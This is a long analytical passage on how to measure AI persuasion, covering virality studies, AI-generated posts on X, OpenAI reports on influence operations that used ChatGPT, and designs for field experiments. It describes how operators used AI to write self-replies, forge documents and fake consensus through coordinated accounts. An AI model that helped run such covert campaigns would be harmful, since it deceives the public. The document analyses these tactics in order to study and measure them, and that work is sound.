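Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get, using only what was known before it was posted. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. Their model of success resembles S = q + e, where q covers everything stable about the content and its author. They scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in retweets that the predictions account for.

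| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content: website, topic, time of posting and past retweets of the same link | Under 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the author, such as follower count | Almost 0.2 |
| The author's average retweets in the past as well | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | Up to 0.48 |

The author's past success alone predicted outcomes almost as well as all the information together, including information about content.

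The text may still matter, because the content measures were coarse and none of them described the quality of an argument. An author's past retweets also reflect how well that author writes, not only how many people follow them. The tweets date from before Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed, so an author's following may matter less on X today. Still, a comparison of AI and human posts that doesn't account for who posted them may mostly measure differences between authors.

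Forecasts improve once a post has started to spread. Cheng (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, found that how much further a Facebook photo would spread became easier to predict as it collected reshares. But when the same photo started several separate chains of reshares, the chains differed greatly in size. Martin and colleagues attribute the predictive power of early results to cumulative advantage, so a forecast based on them can correctly predict a hit without showing that the content is good.

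Luck can even matter more for posts that people are keener to share. Suppose that each share of a post leads to R further shares on average, and that the number varies at random (following a Poisson distribution). Counting the original post, the total then has

> average = 1 / (1 − R), standard deviation = √(R / (1 − R)³).

With R at 0.5, the average and standard deviation are both 2. With R at 0.9, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The post with the higher R spreads much better, but how far it spreads on any one occasion is much harder to predict. Martin and colleagues simulated a similar process on a network of 7 million accounts and found that even small errors in judging a post's appeal made predictions considerably worse.

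### AI-generated posts on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-generated posts with others among 82,076 misleading posts on X. All had a Community Note that raters found helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. A language model classed 6,024 of the posts as AI-generated, based on notes that described them that way. On average, these posts got 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the others.

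The gaps in views and likes shrank after the researchers adjusted for follower count, account age, verification, month, subject and type of media. AI posts then had 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes. The researchers did not adjust for the hour of posting, the day's news or paid promotion. Verification captures a little of the paid promotion, since X sells verification with its Premium subscription, and verified accounts got more views. The researchers also didn't compare AI posts with other posts by the same author.

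The AI posts studied by Drolsbach and colleagues seem to have spread more widely for reasons other than persuasiveness, although the researchers suggest that the wider spread points to "underlying persuasive properties". A model rated 77% of the AI posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and hard-to-believe posts got more likes and views. Most of the AI posts contained an image or video, and they were more often about entertainment. People may share an absurd AI picture because it is funny, without believing it.

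Exposure and sharing are also hard to separate in these data. After adjustment, AI posts had 16% more reposts but also 12% more views, or only about 3% more reposts per view. X's ranking may have shown AI posts to more people, who then reposted them at nearly the usual rate. Alternatively, a few extra early reposts may have brought most of the extra views.

The way posts entered the data could bias the comparison in either direction. Volunteers may ignore a harmless AI picture until it is already popular, which would leave out AI posts that got few views. But an obvious fake may be easy to write a note about, so AI posts could enter the data with fewer views than other misleading posts need. AI posts that nobody recognised count as human ones.

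In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined 24.7 million election tweets from July to September 2024. They classed 1.4% of the texts and 12% of the images as AI-generated. They also identified "superspreaders", accounts with many AI posts that each drew many retweets. These accounts were more likely to subscribe to X Premium, so paid visibility may be a reason for their success. The researchers counted retweets without adjusting for followers, timing or promotion, so the counts can't show whether AI content spreads better than other content from similar accounts.

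The 1.4% figure for text is also uncertain. The detector scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure, in a test where half the tweets were AI-written. That score is compatible with wrongly flagging 1% of human tweets. At that error rate on real tweets, false positives would make up most of the 1.4%, and some of the supposed superspreaders of AI text would be people with a formulaic style.

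Wu and colleagues removed many of these problems by comparing LinkedIn posts by the same author. They also adjusted for month and weekday, but not for paid promotion. They then followed 44,936 authors over time. Those who increased their use of AI got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period than in the first, while those who reduced it got 6.4% less. But those who increased their use also posted 10.7% more often. Someone trying to build an audience may start using AI, post more and make new contacts all at once, so the gain could come from that effort instead of the AI.

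Differences in subject can mislead in a similar way. Li and Bakker found that 49% of the X posts with Community Notes written only by their AI system contained video, compared with 26% of those with notes written only by people. Comparing all AI notes with all human notes would therefore partly measure differences in subject.

### The Breakout Scale and OpenAI's threat reports

In an influence operation, people hide who they are while trying to sway public opinion or politics. Investigators often rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The lowest of its six categories, Category One, is for operations that stay on one platform and never spread beyond their own activity. Higher categories require spread across platforms, then coverage in mainstream media and amplification by prominent people.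 Category Six is for operations that bring about a policy response or a call to violence.

The scale rates how far content travels, not whether anyone believes it. A false story still counts as having broken out if newspapers repeat it to mock it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out the opposite problem, that the scale works poorly for operations that don't need a wide audience. An operation that won the trust of fifty local officials in private messages could rate as low as one nobody noticed. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised this problem in 2025 after finding a business that ran fake political personas for clients and aimed to build relationships.

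OpenAI publishes reports on operations that used ChatGPT. The table draws on The Decoder's coverage of the first of these, and on OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The last row uses Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

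| Report | Operation | Use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including Chinese and Iranian ones | Articles, posts and replies | Two at most |
| June 2026 | Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" campaign | Short comments and cartoons | One |
| August 2026 | Russian promotion of a supposed expert institute | Posts and replies promoting its website | Low Three |
| October 2026 | Russian "Dark Clark" operation in Latin America | Mainly internal reports to a superior | Five |

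Most of these operations reached few people. Posts in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign got little or no engagement. Posts about the supposed institute typically got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. According to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), Nimmo said in June 2025 that AI had not generally brought operations more engagement. He also said that OpenAI had disrupted most of them early, which may be one reason they stayed small.

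"Dark Clark", a Russian operation, is the exception. Bot Mutiny reports that it is the first Category Five operation OpenAI has disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes it alongside an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under false names. But AI text can't explain much of Dark Clark's reach. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to write campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the front organisation's published material was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but a forged document can be effective because readers trust its supposed source, even if it contains no persuasive argument.

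Some evidence of success also comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. The influence campaigns' operators claimed to have placed false stories in news outlets, and they used ChatGPT to update their bosses, according to Huo (2026), *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, so an operation that changed many minds without being noticed would be missing from its reports. Some operations may also have aims other than reach. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* warns against judging Chinese operations by likes and retweets, because they also harass and coerce critics. Such an operation can succeed by frightening a dissident into silence, even if it persuades nobody.

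### Replies that operators write to themselves

Several operations in OpenAI's first report used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, according to The Decoder. In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, fake accounts reposted one another. An operator in the other Chinese campaign in that report wrote a plan for Facebook that recommended having the campaign's own accounts interact to imitate genuine engagement.

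Engagement that an operator produces on its own posts is evidence of neither persuasive skill nor herding, because it includes no response from an independent reader. For example, if an operator publishes a post and writes 40 replies to it, the post has 40 replies even if nobody else sees it.

The replies are an attempt to cause herding, much like the votes that researchers planted in head-start experiments. If we subtracted them, as those researchers subtracted their own votes, many of these operations would have almost no engagement left. Even if real people replied later, an observer would need similar posts without planted replies to know whether the planted ones made a difference. Most of these accounts had too few followers for anyone to see the manufactured agreement, so the failure of these attempts doesn't show that it is harmless.

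*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that groups of AI accounts could fake agreement much better than older bots, which repeat the same message. Each account could have its own voice and history, and together they could make it look as if people from opposing camps agree. The risk is plausible, since participants in experiments by Macy and colleagues changed their stated opinions after seeing which party was more likely to agree with a statement. But the swarm paper does not measure an effect.

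Other research tests ways to find coordinated accounts. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-run campaigns to trace them from beginning to end, and notes that a single system can direct accounts that each look independent. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines an AI-text detector with information about timing, users and topics. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, the method found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This suggests that such campaigns exist, but it isn't evidence that voters believed them.

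Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that apparent agreement can be misleading. It became famous because its agents seemed to be founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. The agents normally act on a regular schedule, so *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used irregular posting as a sign that a person had intervened. None of the six viral themes started with a clearly autonomous agent, and four traced back to accounts with irregular timing. Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human control, but the comment counts were plainly distorted. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, and comments from such bot farms fell to 0.5% of activity after the platform intervened.

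### The argument from missing effects

The economist Karthik Tadepalli takes the lack of visible success as evidence about AI persuasion in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats expert humans in experiments but argues that this does not carry over to the real world. If campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman tool for persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. The main evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026:

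- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Tadepalli links this figure to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising.
- Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Tadepalli gives no separate source for the share, but links an article by Poynter for the claim that campaigns themselves admitted the adverts weren't very effective.
- One campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters got a response from 1.7% of them, and 10–20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. These figures link to CBS News.
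- Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, according to a linked article in *The Washington Post*. Tadepalli argues that if AI adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

Tadepalli adds that influence operations have failed, citing the low ratings in OpenAI's first report. That evidence was already out of date when the article appeared, because the "Dark Clark" rating had been published a month earlier. However, that rating doesn't show that AI text persuades.

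The chatbot campaign failed to reach most of its targets. Of every 100,000 voters it targeted, about 1,700 responded and between 170 and 340 stayed for an hour. Suppose every response led to a conversation as effective as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, which moved 21 percentage points of voters on basic income. The campaign would then change about 360 minds per 100,000 voters targeted, or 0.36%. That effect would be very hard to distinguish from zero, even though the chatbot would be extremely persuasive in conversation.

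The 1.7% response rate also lacks a comparison with human canvassers sending similar texts. If they get the same rate, the chatbot is no worse than they are at starting conversations. The low rate may reflect how people feel about political texts from unknown numbers, whoever writes them. Nobody measured whether the voters who responded changed their views.

The advert figures don't clearly show either kind of failure. Campaigns can buy views, so $187 million probably put the adverts in front of many people, but spending doesn't measure whether viewers believed them. An advert may also count as AI-generated because of its pictures, even if a human consultant wrote the message. If campaigns admitted that the adverts were ineffective, that would be more relevant, but only if they had compared similar voters who did and did not see them, because without that comparison campaign managers can't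 tell what effect the adverts had either.

### Why an election result cannot settle it

Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. They might also have bought more adverts because they expected to lose. Working out the adverts' effect from the result would require knowing what would have happened without them.

Using the polls as a baseline doesn't solve this. Polls include any change of mind that happens before pollsters ask their questions, so only persuasion after the last polls can make a party beat them. Counting a result better than the polls for Republicans as positive,

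> surprise = late effect of AI adverts + late effect of everything else + errors in the polls.

The surprise was about −4 points. That fits equally well with an AI effect of zero, if the other two terms add up to −4, or of +0.7, if they add up to −4.7.

One might expect an effect of about that size if the adverts worked as well as ordinary campaigning. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that traditional methods cost about $100 per persuaded voter. At that price, $187 million would persuade 1.87 million people. With a 90–10 split in spending, Republicans would gain about 1.5 million more of them than Democrats. If all of these people switched sides in an electorate of 110 million, the gap between the parties would move by 2.7 points. If a quarter of them switched too late for the polls, the polls would miss 0.7 points of that movement. The effect could be larger in close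 races, where campaigns concentrate their money, but the effects of their other activities there could be larger too.

The result does count against very large effects. If AI adverts had moved the gap by 10 points after the last polls, other causes would have had to move it by 14 points in the opposite direction. An election result can therefore show that one side's AI is very unlikely to have converted large numbers of voters, but it can't distinguish adverts that work as well as human-made ones from adverts that don't work at all. If the adverts didn't work, it also can't show whether they went unnoticed or failed to convince the people who watched them.

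### More moderate conclusions

Simon expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion. People's attention is hard to get, and their existing views are even harder to change. But Simon doesn't conclude that AI persuasion has failed. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with language models costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people. Traditional methods cost $100 per voter, so a campaign using language models could persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many people with the same money. That would be valuable to a campaign but easy to miss in national results, especially if both parties used language models.

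In the Forethought article, Linch ranks current AI below the median professional with "moderate uncertainty", because its impact in the world seems small apart from some notable exceptions. Linch also suspects that neither experiments nor everyday use brings out everything the latest models can do.

Defenders of the laboratory evidence can reply that almost all of Tadepalli's examples concern reach or totals. None measures the views of people who read an AI argument, as the experiments do. Tadepalli's own explanation supports this reply. Participants in the studies volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source, whereas real canvassers have to stop people from shutting the door. An AI could have all the skill that the experiments measured and still achieve very little under the conditions canvassers face.

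Tadepalli can answer that persuasion, in any sense that matters for elections, includes finding an audience and winning its trust. Tadepalli finds no clear public case of a large effect, although political campaigns and governments have had strong reasons to make AI persuasion work. That is reasonable evidence against large effects from the methods they have tried, but weaker evidence about methods they have hardly used or successes that nobody recognised as AI.

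Tadepalli also wants to use persuasion to judge whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to vaguer ones. For that purpose, it matters whether AI systems lack the ability to win attention or merely lack followers, money and a trusted name. A champion debater with a new account and no followers would probably be ignored too. The records from influence operations and the midterms don't include human persuaders with the same accounts, budgets and voter lists, so they can't show whether people would have done better.

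## How to design a field study that separates the causes

A fair field comparison would give AI and human persuaders the same accounts, budgets and audiences. Researchers have to choose an estimand before running one, because "more persuasive" has at least two meanings, and AI could be more persuasive than humans in one sense and less persuasive in the other.

### Does winning attention count as persuasion?

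On a narrow definition, a system is persuasive if its messages change the people who receive them. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this by randomly assigning people to a private conversation with an AI or a human. Linch uses a much broader definition, "directed social influence and manipulation", which covers any way of changing people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what the persuader wants. This includes building relationships, inventing an ideology and making a view seem widely shared.

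The case for the broad definition is that it covers what people hope for or fear from AI persuasion. A model with mediocre arguments might still get a street closed to cars by picking a good title, posting at the right hour and running fifty accounts that agree with one another. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* warns of this kind of manufactured consensus, and an experiment that hides all reactions would miss it.

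The case against is that broad success depends on things other than the model's abilities, such as money, followers and the platform's rules. The swarm paper itself predicts weaker effects on platforms that don't amplify signs of popularity. The same model could therefore look powerful on one site and harmless on another.

Some of this dispute is only about words, since researchers can measure both quantities and label them clearly. The substantive question is how much of a campaign's success to credit to the model rather than to its resources. A test of the broad ability can address this by giving AI and human campaigners equal resources to use however they like, or by counting the resources as a cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the source of the costs per persuaded voter that Simon cites, takes the second approach. It also found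 that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily than AI ones.

The two definitions need different experiments. For the narrow one, researchers randomly assign texts to readers and keep the social signal and the position the same. For the broad one, they could randomly assign an AI or a human campaign to each of several towns that are considering closing a street, then survey a random sample of residents, including people who never saw the campaign. Votes and signatures would not be good outcome measures, because a campaign can produce those itself.

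Suppose the AI text moves each reader by 6 points and the human text moves each reader by 4, but the AI campaign reaches 10% of residents and the human campaign reaches 20%. The average resident then moves by 0.6 points in the AI towns and 0.8 points in the human-campaign towns. The narrow experiment would correctly show that the AI text has a larger effect per reader, and the broad one would correctly show that the human campaign has a larger effect per resident.

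Residents who never saw a campaign may still hear about it from neighbours. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* defines a total effect that combines the direct effect on each person with the effects people have on one another. It is the difference between the average outcome if everyone gets the treatment and the average outcome if nobody does.

Researchers can also test single parts of the broad ability. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), accounts that appeared to be humans or bots gave symbolic awards to Reddit users. The awards did not make recipients more active or increase their impact on the site, and awards that bots attributed to a lottery could reduce both. Artificial approval therefore doesn't always work, although the researchers caution that schemes that imitate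 human conversation might do better.

### A study with consent

Suppose a forum like r/ChangeMyView agrees to host a study of the narrow question in a section that only volunteers can see. The volunteers learn that AI will write some of the replies to their posts and that some displayed scores will be false, but not which ones. The AI is not allowed to invent a life story.

Taylor and Eckles point out in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) that asking for consent can change who takes part and how they react. Volunteers who expect AI replies may be harder to persuade. But consent doesn't remove the effects researchers want to measure. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, yet one open conversation still changed their views considerably.

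The study begins by randomizing authorship. For each new post, an AI system and a paid human writer each write a reply, with the same time limit and number of drafts. Software picks one at random and publishes it from a neutral account after a fixed delay. In the notation Y(m, s, r), this varies the text m while the signal s and the position r stay the same. Unlike ordinary users in the Zurich comparison, the human writers can't choose the easy posts. Balancing the assignment within groups of posts on similar topics makes the comparison more precise. Some posts should get neither reply, to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

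If votes then accumulated in the usual way, a better reply would get a higher score, and the effects of m and s would mix again. The software therefore hides all scores in half of the threads and displays a score of 40 in the other half, whatever the real votes are. Comparing the two halves isolates the effect of s. Donati and Song's survey experiment is a good model for this. Every participant saw the same three posts, with either no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing ones. The researchers used real Facebook comments but replaced the commenters' names and photos. They gave each pair one male and one female name so that the commenter's apparent sex could not explain the results.

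The software also randomly places the reply first or fifth under the post, which isolates the effect of r. Each thread now has one of eight combinations of author, score and position. This is a factorial design, in which researchers vary several factors independently in the same experiment. Every thread with a reply contributes to all three comparisons, so the study needs fewer threads than three separate experiments would. Researchers can also test whether the factors interact, such as whether the AI's lead disappears when readers see a high score.

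The study also needs additional threads with real scores, and a record of when each reader arrived, what they saw and what they did, to observe amplification as it happens. The first reader of such a thread sees no votes, so their response depends only on m and r. Later readers also respond to s, which earlier readers created. Chupilkin used the order of arrival this way with AI agents choosing papers. When agents could see earlier choices, a paper that was 10 percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten agents was 3.1 points more popular among the other ninety. When agents could not see earlier choices, the later advantage was 0.2 points. The comparison with hidden counts matters because early readers on a real forum may have different tastes from later ones.

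Researchers must also keep deleted threads in the analysis. Suppose that AI and human replies are equally good, and each kind wins 45 deltas in 1,500 threads, a rate of 3%. But some posters find the AI replies irritating and delete 600 of the AI threads without awarding a delta. If researchers count only the surviving threads, the AI's rate rises to 45/900, or 5%, and it appears much more persuasive than the humans. Keeping the deleted threads preserves the comparison created by random assignment, although it doesn't isolate any of the three terms. Researchers must also account for people who skip the final survey. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 594 of the 3,160 participants did not complete it.

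The last step is to choose the right Y. A delta is public and may be a courtesy, so the study should also privately survey the poster's opinion before the reply appears, soon afterwards and some weeks later. Other readers, including those who never vote, can answer the same questions. The last survey matters because effects fade at different rates. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to present social media favourably and paid participants to discuss the subject with it. The conversations moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

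### How many threads the study needs

Suppose that AI replies win a delta in 5% of threads and human replies in 3%. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of threads for each kind of writer is

> n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

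where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500 threads per writer, or 3,000 in total. Smaller differences need far more. Detecting 4% against 3% takes about 5,300 per writer.

An interaction is harder to detect. Suppose that a high score helps human replies more than AI ones:

| | Score hidden | Score of 40 displayed |
|---|---|---|
| AI reply | 4% | 5% |
| Human reply | 2% | 5% |

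The AI leads by 2 points when the score is hidden and by nothing when it is displayed, so the interaction is 2 points. Estimating it involves the random error of all four rates instead of two:

> n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196 + 0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.02² ≈ 3,000 threads in each cell.

The four-cell study would need 12,000 threads, four times as many as for a 2-point difference between writers. The archive of the Zurich experiment that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed covers 1,515 threads from about four months. At that pace, the study would take more than two and a half years.

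Private surveys can require far fewer people, because an opinion on a scale contains more information than a rare yes-or-no event. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per writer, or about 200 if the researchers adjust for earlier opinions that correlate at 0.7 with the later ones. These figures apply only if everyone reads the reply. If only half do, the average difference halves and the study needs four times as many people.

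### When readers influence one another

The calculations for deltas count each thread once because one poster decides whether to award the delta. If some people start several threads, researchers should assign people rather than threads to conditions. Applying the same formula to votes would be a serious mistake. Where readers can see earlier votes, each vote can affect later ones, so a thread with 1,500 voters does not provide 1,500 independent tests of its text.

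Let c be the correlation between the responses of two readers of the same thread. Then n readers provide about as much information as

> n / [1 + (n − 1) × c]

independent ones. If c is 0.05, a thread with 1,000 readers is worth about 20 independent readers, and so is a thread with 10,000. More readers per thread hardly help. More threads do.

A field study can have very few independent units. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an ethics-approved discussion site where people talk to one another under pseudonyms, in some cases with AI agents taking part. The first wave of the experiment had three conditions, with three threads in each. Comparing two conditions therefore involves six threads, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. The clearest possible result is that all three threads in one condition score higher than all three in the other, and this would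 happen by chance, in either direction, 2 times in 20. Analysed by thread, the comparison therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level, however many comments people write. With five threads per condition, the chance of such a clear split falls to 2 in 252.

In a cluster-randomized experiment, researchers assign whole groups, such as threads, forums or towns, to one condition and analyse the groups. The town experiment is one example, and would be expensive. If opinion across similar towns has a standard deviation of 2 points for unrelated reasons, detecting a 1-point difference between the AI and human campaigns requires about 63 towns per campaign, even if the researchers survey every resident. Salganik and Watts faced the same problem with their music market, where each group needed hundreds of people. They used free music to attract 17,271 participants over three experiments,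 and calculated that paying each one $8 would have cost about $138,000.

Groups are also rarely separate. Taylor and Eckles cite research that divided Facebook's users into 1,000 clusters of friends, as separate as its methods allowed. More than 40% of friendships still crossed between clusters. If residents of the AI towns share the campaign with friends in the human towns, the two campaigns will tend to look more alike than they are.

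Treating everyone in a group alike shows the total effect but not how much of it comes from social influence. Taylor and Eckles describe a two-stage alternative, in which researchers randomize the share of each group to treat and then randomly choose the individuals. If untreated residents change their minds more in towns where 80% of people received the text than in towns where 20% did, other residents must have influenced them.

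In a peer-encouragement design, researchers estimate social influence without false votes by encouraging some people to react to an item and measuring how the extra reactions affect somebody else. *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs* (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2016) describes such an experiment with 48.9 million Facebook users. The site made it slightly easier for friends of randomly chosen users to comment on those users' posts, for example by displaying an open comment box. The chosen users could not see this change, so it should have affected them only through the comments and likes they received. The researchers estimated that 10% more feedback led people to write 0.7% more posts and to give others 1.1% more likes.

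On a petition site, researchers could make the signing button more prominent for some visitors and then measure how visitors who see the normal button respond to the higher count. This isolates the effect of the count while using only real signatures. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) adapts the method for people in separate groups, with stronger encouragement in some groups than in others. The adapted method requires that the encouragement stay private, so that one person's prompt doesn't affect whether another person follows theirs.

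The disadvantage is that this design needs a very large sample. The changes on Facebook increased feedback by 0.2% to 1.3%. If 10% more feedback produces 0.7% more posts, 1% more feedback produces about 0.07% more. Only a large platform could detect an effect that small, so outside researchers would need a platform's cooperation or a much stronger encouragement.

### Checks for data already collected

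Most claims about AI persuasion concern content that is already public, so it's too late to randomize anything. Several checks can still show that some explanations are more likely than others.

Amplification affects early votes less than final scores. If AI posts get more votes per view than human posts among their first 50 viewers, herding is an unlikely explanation. If the gap appears only later, amplification probably contributed. A single post can't show this, because a 5% voting rate would give it only two or three votes from 50 viewers. Comparing 5% with 3% takes at least 30 posts of each kind (1,500 early views per group), and more posts if viewers of the same post tend to vote alike. The comparison also requires data on views, which platforms often keep private.

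Repeated releases show how much of a result was luck, but a result can repeat for reasons other than quality. Hogg and Lerman ran each version of their science-story experiment in two parallel worlds. When every participant saw the stories in the same fixed order, with vote counts, the results in the two worlds correlated at 0.90, but the votes were a poor guide to the stories' appeal. The same stories won in both worlds mainly because they were at the top of the list. Someone who reposts an AI text should therefore do so from a different account and at a different time, and do the same with a human text.

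Results for a whole batch are more informative than its best post. An observer should find out how many posts the author published and compare the medians, or the share of posts that passed a low threshold. Publishing more posts tends to raise the best result but not the median or the share. If the author can't or won't say how many posts failed, the hit is weak evidence of anything except that success is possible.

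Blind ratings can test whether a text's success came from the text itself. Researchers remove the author's name, the score and the date, and show hits and flops to people from the intended audience. Asking these readers for their own opinion on the issue before and after reading is better than asking how persuasive the text seems. If the hits change opinions no more than the flops do, the hits probably succeeded for reasons other than persuasive skill. If an AI text changes these readers' opinions but failed in public, it may have lacked an audience.

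Statistical adjustment is the least reliable of these checks. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) uses instrumental variables, as Manzoor and colleagues did for debaters' reputations, to separate herding from the effect of position in existing votes. This method depends on valid instruments, and estimates from simpler methods can be badly wrong. Eckles and colleagues compared their experimental results with estimates from observational Facebook data, adjusted for users' past activity and social circles. The adjusted estimates were about four to six times the experimental ones for posting and for giving feedback to others, but 36% to 68% too low for replies to feedback on a user's own posts, so an analyst can't assume that an adjusted estimate is an upper limit. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) found that adjustment methods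 differed substantially in how well they matched an experiment.

### What each kind of evidence can support

The claims in the last column assume that researchers carried out the study well.

| Evidence | What it identifies | Main threat | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viral AI post | The joint result of text, account, timing and luck | Nobody counts the failures | AI text can succeed here |
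| Many AI and human posts by the same authors | The link between AI use and engagement | Authors use AI when they are also trying harder | Posts with more AI writing get more engagement |
| Reports on influence operations | The reach of operations that investigators caught | Undetected operations are missing | These operations did or did not spread |
| Election results compared with polls | The sum of all late effects and polling errors | Everything else that happened | A very large late effect is unlikely |
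| Launch of an AI tool in some countries only | The average effect of access to the tool | Other changes in the comparison country | Access did or did not raise public support |
| AI tool for randomly chosen advertisers | The effect of the tool on their results | Advertisers and algorithms also behave differently | The tool brings more clicks on this platform |
| Standard A/B test of adverts | The effect of text and audience together | Divergent delivery | This advert does better under these settings |
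| Head-start experiment | The effect of early support | The effect differs between platforms | Early support causes this much extra success here |
| Parallel worlds | How much success varies between releases | Few worlds and an artificial setting | This much of the success is repeatable |
| Covert AI comments beside ordinary human ones | How often the AI comments succeed | People choose what to answer, and posts disappear | AI comments were followed by acknowledged changes of view |
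| Random authorship, hidden scores and private surveys | The difference in persuasive skill | Volunteers may differ from other readers | The AI text persuades these readers more than the stated alternative does |
| AI and human campaigns in randomly assigned towns | The difference in total effect with equal resources | Few towns, and contact between them | The AI campaign changes public opinion more |
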